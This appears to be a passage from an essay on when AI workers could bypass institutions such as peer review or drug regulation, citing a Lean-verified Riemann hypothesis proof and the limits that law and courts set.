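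In mathematics, a new proof usually waits months or years for other mathematicians to referee it. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Formal recognition is slower, and Todd expects it could take several years for the Navier–Stokes solution.

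AI workers can therefore bypass an institution most easily when its job is to check something a computer can also check and no law requires anyone to wait for the result. This is true of much of software development but not of drug approval, where the evidence has to come from patients and selling an unapproved drug is illegal. Even companies made up of AI workers would need contracts, courts and someone to hold responsible. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi deny that general AI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

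Institutions can also change, and Kapoor and colleagues want them to. A superintelligence could design quicker trials that were just as safe, though a legislature or regulator would still have to adopt them. Early evidence on this dispute could come from tracking the sales of companies with hardly any employees. If these companies' share of the economy grew quickly, AI would be bypassing institutions well before GDP growth came near 20%.
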